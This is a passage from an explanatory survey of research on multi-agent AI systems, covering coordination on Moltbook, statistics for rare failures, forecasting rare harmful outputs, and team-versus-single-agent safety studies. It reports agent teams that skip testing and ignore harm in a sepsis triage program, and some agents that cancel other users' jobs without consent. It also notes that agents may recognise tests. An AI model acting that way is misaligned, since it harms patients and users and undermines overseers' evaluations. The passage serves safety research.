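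Reaching this accuracy took about two million queries per post, with one small model and one prompt. Baumann and Starnini expect agents with memories or detailed personalities to need more measurements. A naming-game agent has a limited number of possible memories, but a Smallville agent's log can contain almost anything. The method therefore suits narrow, repeated decisions much better than open-ended behaviour.

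Knowing exactly how often each agent makes each choice may not be enough to predict how well a group does if the agents' choices are linked. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents could complete eight jobs if at least six of them chose service A and at least two chose service B. If the agents choose independently, all with the same probability of choosing A, they complete at most 7.4 jobs on average. In some versions, each prompt contained a random number. With two of the models, groups did much better when each agent had its own number than when all nine had the same one, although the overall split between A and B was about the same in both versions. Agents that share a number are more likely to crowd into the same service.

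### Why Moltbook did not behave like a large naming game

Moltbook is a rough test of whether results from small groups carry over to very large ones. Every group of 24 agents in the original naming-game experiment agreed on one name, but Li and colleagues found little sign that agents influenced one another during Moltbook's first 12 days.

The researchers converted each post into a numerical representation of its meaning. The daily average of these representations soon became almost constant, while individual posts remained very different from one another. Agents' posts did not move towards the kind that had earned them the most upvotes, or become more like a post they had commented on. Both results matched those from randomised data. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations.

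Only 38,830 of the 2.6 million registered accounts posted during those 12 days. Ten accounts wrote about 42% of the 1.8 million comments. Two comments picked at random had at least a 2.5% chance of coming from the same account, as if no more than about 40 equally active accounts had written all the comments.

The agents also had much less reason to agree than naming-game agents, because they chose their own topics and lost no points when their posts differed. The one case of rapid coordination that Li and colleagues describe supports this explanation. Agents wrote thousands of posts to create memecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, and the reward was tied directly to taking part.

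Li and colleagues blame the lack of a shared social memory. But they didn't compare Moltbook with a similar site that has one, and agents in naming games reach agreement without a shared memory. It could still help agents recognise the same leading figures, which is harder than settling on a name.

Agents may also appear to ignore other agents because their owners choose their topics, even if the underlying model is responsive. Repeating the influence tests separately for the regular and irregular posters identified in *The Moltbook Illusion* would show whether this human direction matters.

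The measurements may also have missed some influence. The researchers removed posts repeated verbatim more than 1,000 times, which could be spam or the clearest cases of copying. Comparing the meaning of whole posts would miss a shared word or habit. Their test of commenting compared about 20 posts before and after each comment, but the average author had written only seven or eight posts.

Twelve days may have been too short for agents on Moltbook to reach agreement. On Chirper.ai, agents linked by a follow grew more alike over a year. Moltbook therefore doesn't contradict the naming-game results. It is good evidence that having many agents and comments is not enough to produce agreement within days, but it can't show which missing condition mattered most.

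### From 150 agent-days to a million

A larger system also gives rare events more chances to happen, even if each agent behaves as before. Suppose ten agents run for 15 days, as in Emergence World, and none of them does a certain harmful thing. By the 3/n rule, 150 agent-days without an event are compatible with a rate of up to 3/150, or 2% per agent-day. At that rate, there would be 20,000 events in a million agent-days.

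| Agent-days without an event | Equivalent runs of 10 agents for 15 days | Events still possible in a million agent-days |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 20,000 |
| 1,500 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 20,000 | 1 |

Testing alone can therefore rule out a rare event only if the tests involve more exposure than the real system will have. The table is also optimistic because it treats agent-days in the same world as independent. If most worlds stay peaceful and a few turn violent, a single peaceful run is weak evidence about the total amount of violence across worlds.

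Agent-days may also be the wrong unit if an event requires two particular agents to meet, because the number of pairs then matters. Ten agents form 45 pairs, which gives 675 pair-days in 15 days. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, which gives about 500 million pair-days in 1,000 days, compared with a million agent-days. The same calculation then allows over two million events. This is an extreme case, since most pairs in a large society never meet, but the risk could grow much faster than the number of agents.

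### Forecasting rare behaviour

Counting failures loses information, because two situations without a failure may not have been equally safe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such differences in risk to forecast failures that never occurred during testing. For each query, they estimate the elicitation probability, which is how often the model would produce the unwanted behaviour if it answered that query many times. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries increases.

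The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow a pattern in which

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−d),

where C and d are positive constants. The researchers fit them to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

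Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1%. The values of −ln Q are 6.9 and 4.6, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln Q by two thirds. The forecast is then about 4.6% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each might well have produced no failures.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast the risk of the riskiest single query, using as few as 100 queries in some tests, and report that 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error for those forecasts was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50,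 so some must have been far off. A simpler method that assumed a bell curve had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten.

The direction of the errors matters for safety. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A forecast fitted to only ten queries is sensitive to which queries were in the test. Estimating very small probabilities can also require a huge number of answers to the same query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a way to estimate them with fewer answers and uses the estimates in the same kind of forecast.

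For a society of agents, a researcher could save a thousand moments from the logs, have the model choose its next action many times at each one, and fit a forecast to the riskiest ones. This would be much more informative than knowing only that nothing happened the first time. But the method assumes that later situations resemble the tested ones, and in an open-ended run, agents create new situations for one another and their memories grow. A forecast based on the first week may therefore hold for the first week of other runs but not for the tenth week. Any error caused by agents recognising the test would also carry over into the forecast.

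### One experiment on five models

Agents running on a newer model may behave differently even when nothing else changes. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran the same experiments on five Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to the more capable Mythos Preview. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. In the other task, they built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation and attract millions of views. The table shows how many percentage points lower the team's safety score was than the single agent's. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught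 or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | about 5 | 12 to 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 to 17 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 12 to 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

On the sepsis task, working in a team made little difference for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6, but it made a difference of 35 points or more for the next models. On the recommender task, the most capable model showed the smallest difference. The effect went in the same direction in both tasks, but results from older models or from the other task could not predict its size.

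There were about 30 runs per model and condition, so chance can't explain the largest gap, which is 59 points. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the standard error of a gap is at most about 13 points, less than a quarter of 59. The order of the models is less certain. The gaps for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 differ by 23 points, and the standard error of that difference could be as high as about 18 points.

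Team members were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. On the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. On the recommender task, they consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. A mechanism found in one task may not explain the same result in another.

The most successful remedy carried over better than the size of the problem did. In this remedy, the manager wrote a safety document and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety. This brought teams back to the level of single agents with every model on the sepsis task. On the recommender, it brought teams within a few points of single agents for every model except Opus 4.6, where a gap of eight points remained.

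### More users in the same workspace

Srinivasan and colleagues used only one size of software team, so their results can't show how the gap would change with 100 agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) varied the number of agents. It compared agents that each serve a different person but share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar, with a single coordinator serving everyone.

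| | Srinivasan and colleagues | Paliskara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per team | 9 for software, 11 or 12 for writing consulting proposals | 4 to 16 in most settings, 17 to 52 in the clinic |
| Length of a software or shared-resource run | Until no tasks or messages remained, or a time limit | From 21 real minutes (group orders) to a simulated night (computing budget) |
| Repeats | About 30 per model and condition in the software tasks | Usually 20 per scenario and condition |
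| Models | Five from Anthropic | Up to five, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba |

In the computing-budget setting, teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5, compared with 64% for the coordinator. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. The share of agents that ever acted was also lower in larger teams, falling from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16 with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol.

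In numbers of agents, quadrupling the team reduced Sonnet 5's active agents from about 2.6 to 1.6 and raised GPT-5.6-sol's from about 3.3 to 4. A curve fitted to the three team sizes can't reliably be extended to 100 users, because each size used different scenarios, with different jobs and budgets. Part of the decline may therefore come from the tasks. A proper test would take one scenario and increase its jobs and budget in step with the number of users.

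Opus 5 agents never cancelled or stopped another user's job without consent in this setting, whereas GPT and Qwen agents did so several times per run. Without the three scenarios that had technical errors, 20 runs of each remaining scenario would give about 440 runs for Opus 5. By the same exposure calculation, zero cases in 440 runs are compatible with a rate of up to 0.7%, or about 6,800 affected runs in a million. Another language model judged whether the owner had consented, and Paliskara and colleagues didn't compare its judgments with human ones.

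A team's disadvantage depends on its instructions as well as on how many agents it has. In the clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients and rebook any patients this displaced. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70.5% of cases, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. When the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call, the teams' success rate rose to 95.3%. Sonnet 5 teams also overtook their coordinator. Extrapolating from the original teams would therefore be wrong for any clinic that gives its agents better instructions.

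Larger versions would take a lot of tokens. One run of each of 74 scenarios with Opus 5 teams took about 3.4 billion tokens, so 20 runs of each would take about 68 billion. That is nearly four times as many as 239 personal agents used in four weeks at Edge Esmeralda, and it would cover only one model and one way of organising the agents.
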